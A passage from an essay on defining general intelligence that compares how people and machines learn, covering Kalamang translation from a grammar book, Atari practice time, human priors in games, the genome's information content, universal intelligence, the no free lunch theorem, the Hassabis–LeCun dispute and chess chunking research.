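| Five similar examples for each word | 900 | 38.9 | 33.4 |

Nearly all of the benefit came from the book's example sentences. The explanations raised the score when the model had nothing else, but they also mention many Kalamang words. The share of the test's vocabulary that appeared somewhere in the prompt accounted for 84% of the variation in scores into Kalamang and 87% into English. Once Aycock and colleagues allowed for vocabulary, the explanations had no significant further effect. An older kind of translation model, trained for an hour on the example sentences, translated into Kalamang about as well as Gemini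 did with the whole book.

The person and the models therefore had the same book but may have learned from different parts of it. Aycock and colleagues note that people usually learn this kind of task best from examples with explanations. They also found faults in the human side of the comparison. The person may have kept learning from the test sentences while translating them. In the Gemini team's study, the person also rated both their own translations and the models'. Each test set had only 50 short, easy sentences. The book was written for linguists rather than learners, which made it harder for both the person and the models to learn from.

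Later studies differ on whether models can follow a grammar at all. *Reasoning over Grammar* (2026) reviews several studies in which grammatical explanations added little to translation, and in one of them, prompting the model to reason step by step made the results worse. Petty and colleagues avoided overlap with known languages by inventing pairs of languages. Each grammar rule has two sides, and one might put the verb before its object while the other puts it after. The model gets all the rules and a sentence to translate, and only an exact translation counts.

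GPT-5 was almost perfect with the smallest grammars and shortest sentences, which shows that it can use rules it has not seen before. Its accuracy fell sharply as the grammars approached several thousand rules, about the size needed to model a human language. Changing the word order made almost no difference. The models' most common mistakes were picking the wrong word, inventing one, or leaving the original word in place, so they had more trouble finding words in a long list than following the structure. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and newer models may handle larger grammars.

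Training can also improve a model's ability to use such a book. Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, took a model with 4 billion weights and had it practise translating other little-documented languages. Each prompt came with dictionary entries, example sentences and, where available, passages of grammar. Some copies learned by imitating correct translations and others by reinforcement learning, with the overlap score as the reward. These are the average scores on a 0–100 scale, using a measure that differs slightly from the one above:

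| | Romansh varieties used in training | Five unrelated, untrained languages |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34 | 18 |
| Imitation | 60 | 9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 52 | 27 |

Reinforcement learning raised the model's score on Kalamang, one of the five untrained languages, from 26 to 35. Imitation taught the model particular languages and made it worse at most others, while reinforcement learning taught it something about how to use a dictionary and examples. That skill is part of the prior knowledge in the definition. A trained linguist would bring the same kind of skill to the book and an ordinary reader would not, so two learners given the same 500 pages are not in the same position. Current models may also have an advantage that Tanzer's did not, because the Kalamang grammar is openly published and could be in their pretraining data.

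### Practice time on Atari games

Counting practice from the start of a task requires no estimate of what each learner already knew. Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) counted it this way in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* for DQN, a DeepMind network that learned 49 Atari games by reinforcement learning. DQN reached or passed human level on 29 of them. It learned each game from scratch, from the pixels on the screen and the score, by playing for about 924 hours, or 38 days without a break. The professional gamer it was compared with had about two hours of practice on each game, and had probably played some of them before.

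DQN had particular trouble with Frostbite, in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. Even after 924 hours it scored less than 10% of what the professional did. Improved versions soon did much better, reaching 83% and then 96%. The learning curve of the version that reached 83% shows how much the verdict depends on the time allowed:

| Practice on Frostbite | Score as a share of the professional's |
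|---|---|
| 2 hours | under 3.5% |
| 116 hours | 19% |
| 231 hours | 46% |
| 924 hours | 83% |

Random play scores about 1.5%, so the network had learned almost nothing in the two hours the human had. If the definition allows 924 hours, the same network comes close to passing.

Two of the researchers also tried Frostbite themselves. After watching an expert on YouTube for two minutes and practicing for 15 to 20 minutes, they matched or beat the professional's average score. The experiment was informal, and both players had thought a great deal about the game. It still shows another problem with giving a human and a machine the same information, because DQN had no way to learn from watching someone else play. Nor could anyone tell DQN to get the lowest possible score, or to beat a friend by only a little. A person can take up such a goal after hearing one sentence, but Lake and colleagues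 expected that the network would need retraining.

Practice on other games narrowed the gap somewhat. A system called Actor-Mimic first learned 13 games by imitating expert networks. After one or two million frames of a new game, or about five to nine hours of play, it could then reach scores that took an untrained network four or five million frames. Lake and colleagues thought people could reach those scores in a few minutes.

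Those results are a decade old. More recently, Astra usually needed fewer actions than the median human on the turn-based games of ARC-AGI-3. The two results are not directly comparable, because Atari games also demand quick reactions, but machines no longer always need far more practice on a new game than people do. Unlike DQN, Astra started with extensive pretraining.

A reviewer of Lake and colleagues' article objected that DQN started from nothing, while a person meets each game as one more in a long series of related problems, so the two were solving different tasks. Lake and colleagues agreed and said this was their point, because people never start from scratch and a machine meant to learn like a person should not have to either.

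### Removing what people already know

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much that head start helps. They built a game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and an angry pink creature, fetches a key and takes it to a door. Then they redrew it to hide familiar cues without changing the underlying game or the shortest solution. A separate group of 120 people played each version for the first time, without being told the goal.

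| Version | Average time | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 minutes | 3.3 |
| Plain blocks in place of recognisable objects | 4.3 minutes | 11.1 |
| Misleading objects, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 minutes | 13.7 |
| Plain blocks hidden among identical decoys | 7.7 minutes | 20.2 |
| Background that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes | 10.7 |
| The same, with every platform and ladder different | 7.6 minutes | 14.8 |
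| All of these cues hidden | 20 minutes | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. When both were drawn as plain blocks, only 42 of 120 people reached the key first. Players had been relying on what they knew about keys and doors, and they had to explore when they couldn't use that knowledge. With all the cues hidden, their paths were close to random, and so many people gave up that the researchers raised the pay to encourage them to finish. The 20-minute average may understate how long people needed, since those who quit were probably not the fastest.

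The players could still rely on objects falling downwards and the left arrow moving the character left. Changing either of those in the original game raised the average time to about 3 minutes. When the researchers hid all the visual cues, reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, they could barely finish the game themselves, although they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

A more complex picture might be harder for any learner, so Dubey and colleagues tested a reinforcement-learning program on smaller versions of the game. Hiding what the objects were, where they were or what could be climbed made no significant difference to the program. Making similar things look different roughly doubled the practice it needed. The program's network was built to treat a pattern the same way wherever it appears on the screen, so even this program, which might seem to start from nothing, had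 some built-in knowledge.

Recognizing familiar pictures explains only part of why people needed less practice than the program. In a simple game that both could finish, people needed about 3,000 action inputs with familiar pictures and 6,500 without them. The program needed about 4 million either way, or some 22 hours of play at the human pace. Even without familiar pictures, the program needed about 600 times as many inputs as people did. The experiment cannot show whether people had other useful knowledge, such as the idea that games have goals, or were better at learning from each attempt.

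Prior knowledge can also make people do worse. In another small game, 30 people saw a princess, assumed that she was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random found hidden rewards and collected almost four times as much as the people did.

### Counting from birth

A person may learn a game in two minutes, but the learning time is much longer if we count from birth. One way to compare the information given to a human and a machine is to count words. Warstadt, Choshen and colleagues (2023) announced the BabyLM Challenge in *Call for Papers*. In the challenge, researchers train language models on amounts of text based on how much language children receive. One track allows 10 million words and another 100 million. A child who heard 25,000 words a day would reach 100 million in about eleven years.

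Large language models, by contrast, train on trillions of tokens. Even allowing for tokens being shorter than words, a child hearing 25,000 words a day would need roughly 80,000 years to hear one trillion tokens. Measured by the words they hear from birth, people learn language far more efficiently than these models do.

But children receive much more than words. BabyLM's third track limits the amount of text but lets entrants add other kinds of data. Suppose, for illustration, that a child's eyes supply one megabyte of information a second for twelve hours a day. By age one, the child would have received about 16 terabytes, more than the roughly 4 terabytes received by a model trained on a trillion tokens at four bytes each.

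Bytes are a poor measure of useful information, since a baby may spend an hour looking at the same ceiling. People born blind receive no visual data, yet they learn to talk, reason and work in many jobs, so much of that data cannot be essential for general learning. They still have touch, hearing and a body, and a body lets a child choose what to find out next. A child who wants to know whether a spoon always falls can drop it again, whereas a model in pretraining is given whatever text comes next.

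A newborn may also start with some knowledge. Dubey and colleagues report that the developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke and others have found that two-month-old infants expect objects to move as connected, bounded wholes. This expectation is part of the core knowledge on which Chollet based his puzzles. Infants group things by similarity at three to five months, and recognise individual objects quickly and accurately only at 18 to 24 months. Lake and colleagues add that children understand early that other people have goals and beliefs, so a child watching someone play a game can work out which things on the screen are good or bad.

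Dubey and colleagues noticed that the knowledge infants acquire earliest was also the most important in their game, but the times support this ranking only weakly because the differences are small. The version with decoys hid what the objects were as well as where they were. After subtracting the effect of hiding what they were, the decoys themselves added 3.4 minutes. By the same method, hiding similarity added 2.9 minutes, hiding what could be climbed added 2.9, and hiding the objects' identity added 2.5.

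Even evidence from two-month-olds doesn't settle what is inborn, because two months is enough time to learn something. Lake and colleagues take no firm position on how much of this early knowledge comes from genes. The question matters a great deal when counting experience from birth, because knowledge of objects is a prior if it is inborn but experience if the infant learned it in the first weeks of life.

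### Counting from the start of evolution

Animals offer clearer evidence of inborn knowledge. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, notes that a colt can walk within hours of birth and that spiders hatch ready to hunt. Related species of deer mice dig burrows of different shapes, and a mouse raised by a mother of another species still digs its own species' kind of burrow. Zador concludes that most animal behaviour comes from the genome rather than from clever learning, but adds that humans spend longer learning than perhaps any other animal.

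The genome is too small to contain a finished brain. Zador gives its length as about 3 billion nucleotides. Each is one of four chemical letters and so carries at most two bits, which makes 750 megabytes in all, or 800 with the often-quoted figure of 3.2 billion. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 connections each. To name the target of one connection takes log₂ 10¹¹ ≈ 37 bits, so a complete list would need

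10¹⁴ connections × 37 bits = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

A complete wiring diagram of the brain would take about 600,000 times as much information as the genome can hold, even if all of the genome described the brain. Zador infers that the genome must instead contain rules for wiring a brain. These rules set up a basic structure, and experience fills in the details. For example, people have a brain area specialised for faces but have to learn which faces belong to their relatives.

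How much information a baby starts with depends on whether one counts only the genome or also the evolution that produced it. The genome holds 750 megabytes. A language model with 4 billion weights, which is small by current standards, takes up 8 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, more than ten times as much. But the genome is the result of selection over hundreds of millions of years among what Zador calls "countless quadrillions of individuals." If the lives of all those ancestors count as the baby's experience, no model's training data is nearly as large.

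Evolution was also a poor form of teaching. An animal's whole life provides a single number as feedback, roughly how many offspring it left, whereas Turing's child machine would have received many rewards and punishments.

### Whether pretraining is more like evolution or childhood

How efficiently language models learn compared with humans depends heavily on whether pretraining is treated as the equivalent of evolution or of childhood. If it is like evolution, the trillions of training tokens are part of what the model inherits, and its own experience begins with its first prompt. If it is like childhood, those tokens count as experience, and the model learns extremely slowly.

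Pretraining can be compared to evolution because it happens once, before anyone uses the model, and gives every copy the same starting point. What the model then learns from a prompt resembles what an animal learns in its life. Lake and colleagues report that some advocates of deep learning already made this argument in 2016, treating evolution as an immense pretraining phase. Zador suggests that training networks on labelled examples could be called "supervised evolution" about as accurately as "supervised learning". He describes evolution as an outer loop that adjusts the starting point over generations, and learning as an inner loop within one life.

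The main objection is that pretraining passes on far more detail than a genome does. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* proposes that compressing a brain's wiring into a small genome favours simple circuits that an animal can reuse when circumstances change. A language model inherits all its trained weights without this compression. Those weights also contain facts that no genome does, such as the rules of the card game hearts and the names of capital cities.

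Pretraining can be compared to childhood, when people learn language. It turns a network that knows no language into one that can hold a conversation by adjusting connections in response to data, much as experience changes a child's brain. The analogy is weakest on the amount of data and how it arrives. No child reads a trillion words or learns to speak only by predicting other people's text, without ever getting a reply.

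Training an artificial network is better treated as distinct from both evolution and a lifetime's learning. Zador observes that it has to provide what a person gets from both, because the network begins without an inherited brain. A language model's training text also adds something that neither gives a person directly, the written results of millions of other people's lives. A child born today benefits from that record too, but only through the small part she reads or is taught.

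An evaluator comparing a human with a machine can't put all of pretraining in one category. Some of it substitutes for what humans inherit, some for what they learn growing up, and some is study that no human has ever done. Nobody knows how to divide a trillion tokens among these three categories.

### Whether unequal comparisons are worth making

The learning definition can still be useful even though no machine can ever get the same information as a human. Making the information equal from birth would mean giving a machine a human body and bringing it up in a family, and the machine would still lack what humans inherit. Requiring equal information would also rule out comparisons between people. A professional gamer and a novice have different pasts, and so do two pupils in one classroom, but teachers still learn something from giving the pupils the same lesson.

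A comparison between unequal learners can be informative if the one known to have started with less ends up ahead, because the other's advantage can't explain the result. People, for example, can recognise a new written character after seeing it once. Lake and colleagues estimate that most people have met at most a few hundred characters, and report on systems that had practised on about 150 from five alphabets. People made errors on 4% of new characters and the best neural network on 23%. After training on thirty alphabets, far more than most people ever see, the network still made two to three times as many errors as people. A lack of practice with characters therefore couldn't account for the difference, although people's lifetime of seeing and drawing other things might. A program with built-in knowledge of pen strokes matched people after only five alphabets, so not all machines needed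 more data for this task at that time.

The Kalamang result is harder to interpret because the models and the person each had advantages. The models had read more about languages than any linguist, which makes their shortfall more significant. The person had spent years talking to people about real things, and may have learned during the test. Astra's efficiency on ARC-AGI-3 is similarly hard to interpret because outsiders don't know how many puzzle games were in its training data.

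Which inequalities matter also depends on the purpose of the comparison. An employer who wants to know how much instruction a system needs before it can do a job should count only the instruction it gets from the first day at work, as she does with a new employee whose schooling she didn't pay for. A scientist who wants to know whether a network learns from data as well as a brain does has to start counting earlier, and will get a less certain answer.

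Experimenters can avoid comparing learners with different prior experience by studying one kind of learner and varying the information it gets. Dubey and colleagues did this by comparing people with other people, and Aycock and colleagues by giving one model different parts of a book. An evaluator repeating the Kalamang study could combine these approaches by choosing a language whose grammar has not yet been published, recruiting both linguists and ordinary readers, and giving each person and model the examples, the explanations or both. She would also have to set a time limit and decide whether people and models may keep what they learn from one test sentence to the next.

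## Whether any learner, humans included, can learn any task

If "any task" is taken literally, no learner can learn every task. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, describe a game in which a man lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" The player gets the note if she says yes and loses it if she says no. By the thirteenth note, a sensible player says yes every time, but saying yes to that note gets her shot. A second game could have the same first twelve rounds but make saying no to the thirteenth note fatal instead. The player can't tell from those rounds which game she is in, and either answer would kill her in one of the two.

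Legg and Hutter concluded that the intelligent choice is the one most likely to succeed given what the player knows, even if it sometimes fails. They defined intelligence as an "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and then made the range as wide as they could.

### Universal intelligence

Their formula gives an agent a single score for its performance in every environment that a computer could simulate:

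Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

- π is the agent, a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, a rule for what the agent observes next and how much reward it gets.
- E is the set of all computable environments in which the total reward can never exceed 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in μ.
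- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ, the same measure of complexity that Chollet writes as H.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

In one of the environments, the agent can go up or down, and in round k it receives a reward of 2^(−k) if it switches direction from the previous round. An agent that alternates collects every reward, while one that acts at random gets half of them on average. If the shortest description of this environment were 20 bits long, its weight in the sum would be 2^(−20), or about one in a million. A 30-bit environment would have about a thousandth of that weight.

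Some weighting is unavoidable because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter chose one based on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Most people asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, and its next value is 58. Agents that expect simple patterns do better because simple environments carry more weight.

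Deep Blue gets a very low score because chess is a complex environment with little weight and the program is useless in nearly all others. A crude program that records which action has brought reward after each observation would score higher, because many environments have regularities it can exploit.

The formula measures only performance. But the agent isn't told which environment it is in, so it has to learn in order to do well in many of them, and it loses reward while it learns.

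No one can calculate Υ, because it requires an infinite number of environments and K, which is uncomputable for the reason given for Chollet's formula. Legg and Hutter accepted this because they were offering a definition, not a test. They suggested estimating the score by using randomly generated programs as environments. They also described AIXI, the agent with the highest possible score. It considers every environment that fits what it has observed, weights each by its simplicity, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI is also uncomputable, so nobody can build it.

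Other researchers object to the weights. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet the rest determine nearly the whole score. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

### The choice of reference machine

The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, called the reference machine in the theory. Switching machines changes this length by at most the length of a program that translates between them. Legg and Hutter recognised that the choice of machine could change how agents rank, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machines were simple.

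Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how much the choice of reference machine can change an agent's score if nothing restricts it. Suppose that AIXI, built with one reference machine, starts by going up. They define an environment that gives an agent no reward from then on if it starts by going up, and gives any other agent the maximum reward forever. They then choose a second reference machine that gives this environment 99.9% of the total weight. When this second machine is used to score agents from 0 to 1, the same AIXI scores at most 0.001, while any agent with a different first move scores at least 0.999. With a similar construction, they can bring any computable agent, even one that does nothing, as close as they like to the top score.

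Leike and Hutter call such machines unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. If a rule allowed only machines with short translations to and from a standard machine, someone would still have to choose the standard. Leike and Hutter conclude that the score is subjective. Even when a formula covers every computable task, someone has to decide which tasks matter most.

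### The no free lunch theorem

Giving every task equal weight is possible when the set of tasks is finite, but it makes learning useless. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, describe a theorem that David Wolpert proved in 1996. If every way of labelling a finite set of inputs 0 or 1 is equally likely, every learner has an average accuracy of exactly 50% on the inputs whose labels it has not seen.

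The smallest interesting case has inputs of two bits. There are four inputs, each with two possible labels, which makes 2⁴ = 16 possible functions. Suppose a learner has seen the labels of 00, 01 and 10:

| Input | Label seen | If the function is OR | If the function is XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | not seen | 1 | 0 |

There are 16 functions that take two bits and return one. Suppose a learner sees the labels for three of the four inputs, which are 0 for 00, 1 for 01 and 1 for 10. Only two functions fit these labels. OR gives 1 when at least one bit is 1, and XOR gives 1 when exactly one bit is. They disagree about 11, so either guess is right for one function and wrong for the other. Any other three labels also leave two functions that disagree about the missing one, so every learner that makes a definite guess is right for eight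 of the 16 functions. More intelligence doesn't change this, and more data helps only if it includes the missing label.

Goldblum and colleagues also describe a version that doesn't average over tasks. For every learner, there is some task on which it will probably do badly while another learner does perfectly.

Both results apply to people as much as to machines. But the 50% average depends on all labellings being equally likely, and Goldblum and colleagues argue that this is far from true of real problems. Almost all random labellings are patternless, and at most about one random string in a million can be shortened by 21 bits or more. The researchers trained networks on several real datasets and used the predictions to compress the labels to far less than the size random labels would need.

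Real problems from different fields also seem to have similar kinds of structure. Goldblum and colleagues took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, turned each row into an image with one pixel per entry, and gave the images to networks designed to find patterns among neighbouring pixels in photographs. The arrangement of pixels in these images had no meaning, but the networks still predicted the labels well. The researchers attribute nearly all of this success to a preference for simple solutions.

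The theorem doesn't show that a machine needs human preparation for each task, because a program could choose a suitable learning method for each problem. People sometimes cite the theorem to argue that an expert must make this choice. But Goldblum and colleagues calculate that if a program picked the best of 100 million models using 20,000 test examples, the chosen model's error on new data would be within 3.4 percentage points of its error on those examples, with a probability above 99%. Legg and Hutter had already replied that the theorem doesn't apply to their measure, because they don't weight environments equally.

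### The argument that humans are specialised

Goldfeder and colleagues use the theorem in a broader argument against the idea of AGI:

1. People who call human intelligence general mean either that an educated adult can do a wide range of things or that humans can specialise in any given task.
2. Evolution adapted humans to tasks that mattered for survival, and they cannot learn to do many other tasks at a high level.
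3. Human intelligence is therefore specialised, and it seems general only because people define generality by what humans can do.
4. If a definition of AGI covers every computable task, no system with finite resources can meet it.
5. If it covers only human tasks, or only valuable ones, what it defines is not general.
6. Definitions of AGI are therefore either infeasible or incoherent.

Their evidence about evolution includes Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers have much more trouble with things people find easy, such as walking, than with some things people find hard, such as playing chess. Walking feels easy because the ability evolved over such a long time. The paradox shows that people are poor judges of which tasks are difficult for machines. It also shows that human abilities are uneven, but a learner with uneven abilities can still learn a very wide range of tasks.

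Goldfeder and colleagues argue that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player of all time, is good at chess only by human standards, because an ordinary computer can now run a program that plays much better. If the best human specialist is this far from what is possible, they argue, human adaptation can't be general.

Humans can learn chess, as Carlsen plainly did, but this example shows that the highest level they can reach is low. It would show that they can't learn chess only if learning a task meant reaching a level close to the best that any system could reach. By that standard, people can't learn arithmetic either, since a pocket calculator is faster and more accurate than any person.

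The argument that AGI is infeasible also relies on limited resources. If a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, the share for each one approaches zero. This is a good objection to a system that must already be able to do everything. But a learner doesn't have to use energy on a task until it meets it, and an accountant who could learn plumbing uses almost no energy to keep that ability. What she learns for one task may also help with another. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when they share structure, but note that it can hurt performance when the tasks compete for the same network. They therefore expect a specialist at protein folding to beat a system that must also do laundry, unless that system contains specialised parts of its own.

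The charge of incoherence depends on "general" meaning "unlimited", which it usually doesn't. A general hospital, for example, doesn't treat every illness. If "general" means broad, AGI is a matter of degree and a definition limited to human tasks is coherent. Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate the objection that they are only arguing about a word. They reply that the word matters when it names the goal of a whole field, because researchers who believe humans are general may settle for copying them. That is a reason to choose the goal carefully, but it doesn't make a goal limited to human tasks incoherent.

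### General and universal intelligence

Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who co-wrote the paper with Goldfeder, had already claimed publicly that general intelligence does not exist. In December 2025 Demis Hassabis replied that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence" and that brains are "extremely general", according to The Decoder. Hassabis conceded that, because of the no free lunch theorem, any practical, finite system must specialise to some degree.

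Hassabis still maintained that the human brain, like current AI models, could in theory learn any computable task given enough time, memory and data. An article on Webull also reports that he answered the chess example by pointing out that humans evolved to hunt and gather but went on to invent chess, science and modern engineering. Elon Musk commented that "Demis is right". Crypto India Magazine's *Demis Hassabis and Yann LeCun Clash* quotes LeCun clarifying that he objected to using "general" to mean "human level".

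Hassabis compared the brain to a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any computation if it has unlimited memory and time. A patient person with enough paper can likewise follow the steps of any program. But a learner has to discover the program, which is different from following it. In the two-bit example, a learner with unlimited memory and time would still have a 50% chance of guessing the missing label correctly.

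Hassabis's condition also includes enough data, which makes it too easy to meet. If a task has a finite number of inputs, a program given enough data can store the correct answer for every input and look it up. That program could eventually learn any such task, but no one would call it intelligent. Hassabis doesn't treat this theoretical ability as enough for AGI. Fortune (2026) reported that he gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving within the decade, but not through models built exactly like today's, and said one or two more breakthroughs might be needed.

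Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that the brain is even approximately a Turing machine. They add that even if it were, a person with finite memory, time and attention could handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. A simple count supports the second point. A task with 60 yes-or-no inputs has 2⁶⁰ possible situations, and if the task has no pattern, a learner has to store a separate answer for each. If the brain has 10¹⁴ connections, that is more than 10,000 answers per connection.

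But every physical machine has the same problem. With 300 inputs, there are more possible situations than atoms in the observable universe. If generality means the share of all possible tasks that a system can learn, then a person, a thermostat and any computer anyone ever builds all score practically zero, so this measure can't show that humans are narrow compared with anything else. Being unable to learn a task without any pattern also isn't much of a loss, since no one could learn it except by memorising the answers.

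The two sides agree more than the exchange suggests, since neither claims that humans are universal learners. Legg and Hutter suggested in 2007 that humans might not score very highly on their measure, because much of the brain is specialised for processing information from the human senses. The two sides still disagree about how broadly humans can learn within the problems that have some structure, and neither offers a measurement of this.

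### Any task a human can learn

The more modest wording, "any task a human can learn", excludes impossible tasks but doesn't specify which humans set the standard.

| Whose abilities count | What a system would have to be able to learn |
|---|---|
| One typical adult | To play a reasonable game of chess |
| The best person at each task | To play like Carlsen and compose like Beethoven |
| Humanity working together | To develop chess, modern science and engineering from scratch |

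Each side in the dispute switches between these standards. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that an educated adult isn't general because she can't play chess like a grandmaster, which holds her to the standard of the best person. Hassabis answers the Carlsen example by citing science and engineering, which no individual could have created. People built them over many generations, each starting from what others had written down or taught.

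The typical-adult standard requires a machine to cover the tasks that one typical adult could learn in a year. The best-person standard requires it to cover every task that at least one person could learn in a year, to the level of the most talented learner at each task. No human meets that standard, so if it defines general intelligence, no individual human has general intelligence. Humanity's combined abilities are broader still, because people can do things as a group that none of them could do alone.

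Definitions that specify a kind of person, such as the well-educated adult of Hendrycks and colleagues, are easier to apply. The best-person standard is more useful for asking whether a machine could replace every specialist. If the standard is humanity as a whole, a fair test should probably let many copies of the machine work together and allow for the centuries that people needed.

The wording also leaves open whether physical tasks count. Hassabis's definition covers only cognitive tasks, which Goldfeder and colleagues cite as one reason it isn't general. They mention Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a machine has to go into a random kitchen and make a cup of coffee. The machine needs arms for this, as well as the ability to find the coffee and work out how an unfamiliar coffee maker operates.

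A system without a body can't make coffee, but that alone isn't evidence that it learns badly. A surgeon who loses the use of her hands can no longer operate, but she can still learn. An evaluator could test the system's ability to learn by giving it a robot that a human operator can already use to make coffee, and seeing whether it can learn to control the robot. Leaving out physical tasks would make the standard much easier for machines to meet, because Moravec's paradox suggests that these tasks require many of the skills that are hardest for computers.

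### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, which requires a system to be able to learn to exceed humans at "any task humans can do" and to learn useful tasks that humans can't do. They say Chollet's definition is the closest to theirs, but they object to his calling human-like intelligence general and using humans as the benchmark.

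They require a definition to be feasible, consistent and possible to assess. Their definition is feasible in one important respect, because the system doesn't have to master everything in advance. But "any task humans can do" is as broad as the human-centred definitions they reject, and exceeding humans is harder than matching them. At some tasks it is impossible. For example, a careful person can play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so no machine can do better. A looser version in the same paper requires only "anything important that we can do", which would avoid the problem if tic-tac-toe is unimportant.

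Wanting one system that can adapt to any human task also seems to conflict with wanting different AIs for protein folding and laundry. Chollet's distinction between a learner and the skill programs it produces offers a way to reconcile the two. One broad learner could produce a specialist for each job, as the AlphaZero algorithm produced separate networks for chess and Go. On this reading, the learner is general in the ordinary sense.

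The proposed measure, speed of adaptation, makes no allowance for prior knowledge as Chollet's formula does, so a system trained on a task beforehand would seem to adapt instantly. An evaluator also has to combine speeds on different tasks and, because "useful" is undefined, has to choose how much weight each task gets. With made-up figures for two systems, that choice can decide which one wins:

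| | Days to learn accounting | Days to learn nursing | Average, equal weights | Average, accounting weighted 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 1 | 100 | 50.5 | 10.9 |
| System Y | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Leike and Hutter found this problem in universal intelligence, where the ranking depends on the reference machine. People can at least discuss usefulness and partly measure it, for example by what someone would pay for the work.

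Goldfeder and colleagues' definition doesn't require any particular design, but they favour self-supervised learning, in which a system learns from the structure of unlabelled data, and world models, which let it simulate the results of its actions. Language models already use self-supervised learning, but Goldfeder and colleagues argue that their errors accumulate as the output gets longer. If each token has a probability e of being wrong, the chance that n tokens are all correct is (1 − e)ⁿ. With an error rate of 0.1%, that is about 37% for 1,000 tokens and 0.005% for 10,000. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that a model can't recover from one. Models that check and revise their reasoning don't fit the second assumption, and Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show that a language model can get through long games despite any errors it makes.

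Chen evaluates definitions of intelligence using Carnap's criteria for replacing a vague concept: similarity to the old concept, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. A replacement may differ considerably from the old concept if it is more useful to science. Carnap's example was the zoologists' concept of fish, which excludes whales although everyday usage had included them. Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence is simple enough, and its focus on adaptation gives researchers something to measure. It is less exact than it looks, because "exceed humans" doesn't specify which humans. It also departs from AGI, which matters to anyone asking whether a machine can learn as people do. A machine that learned every human task exactly as quickly and as well as the best human learners would meet most learning definitions of AGI but not qualify as Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence.

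## Intuition, experience and what each contributes to learning

A common explanation of why people pick up a new card game so quickly is that they use intuition, while a machine needs training. As an argument, it has four steps:

1. People learn new tasks by intuition.
2. Intuition is not training.
3. A language model gets its abilities from training.
4. Human learning is therefore different in kind from pretraining.

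An intuition is a fast judgement whose grounds the judge cannot state. A hearts player has one when she feels sure that the opponent on her left holds the queen of spades but can't say why. She makes the judgement in perhaps a second, without practising anything, just as a trained network outputs a move without training. An argument that contrasts human intuition with machine training therefore compares how a person makes a judgement with how a machine acquired the ability to make one. It would imply a difference in kind even if both had learned in the same way. To compare how they learned, we need to know where the player's intuition came from.

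### Intuition as recognition

Herbert Simon, one of the creators of the General Problem Solver, thought intuition came from memory. An expert recognizes a cue in a situation, and the cue brings back stored information that provides the answer. "Intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition," he wrote in 1992, in a passage that the psychologists Kahneman and Klein endorsed in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). On this view, a nurse who senses that an infant is gravely ill is doing much the same thing as someone who notices that a friend looks tired.

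Much of the evidence comes from chess. The psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that masters considered no more moves than weaker players did, but were much better at thinking of good ones. Masters could also look at a position for five seconds and then rebuild it almost perfectly. Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated this test with a master, a strong amateur and a beginner. They used positions from the middle of real games, with 24 to 26 pieces, and positions in which they had placed the pieces at random.

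| Pieces placed correctly after five seconds | Real positions | Random positions |
|---|---|---|
| Master | about 16 | about 2 |
| Strong amateur | about 8 | about 2.5 |
| Beginner | about 4 | about 3 |

The master's general memory was therefore no better than anyone else's. Chase and Simon explained his advantage by "chunks", familiar groups of pieces that a player remembers as single items. If short-term memory holds about five items and each is a chunk of four or five pieces, a player can remember 20 or more pieces. A random board contains few familiar groups, so the advantage disappears. In a further test, the master recognised four of nine positions but rebuilt those hardly any better than the rest (83% of the pieces compared with 79%), so his advantage did not come simply from remembering famous games. Chase and Simon estimated that a master knows 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, which take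 about a decade of serious play to acquire.

Textbooks later reported that skill makes no difference on random boards. *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) showed that this was slightly wrong. In 12 of the 13 experiments it collected, the strongest players remembered more than the weakest. The exception was Chase and Simon's experiment, which had only three players. The advantage was small, about one extra piece for every 400 points of chess rating, compared with about five on real positions.

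The correction fits the recognition account well, because a player who has stored more patterns will more often recognize one that appears by chance on a random board. In Gobet and Simon's computer simulations, the program also recalled random positions better as it learned more chunks from real games.

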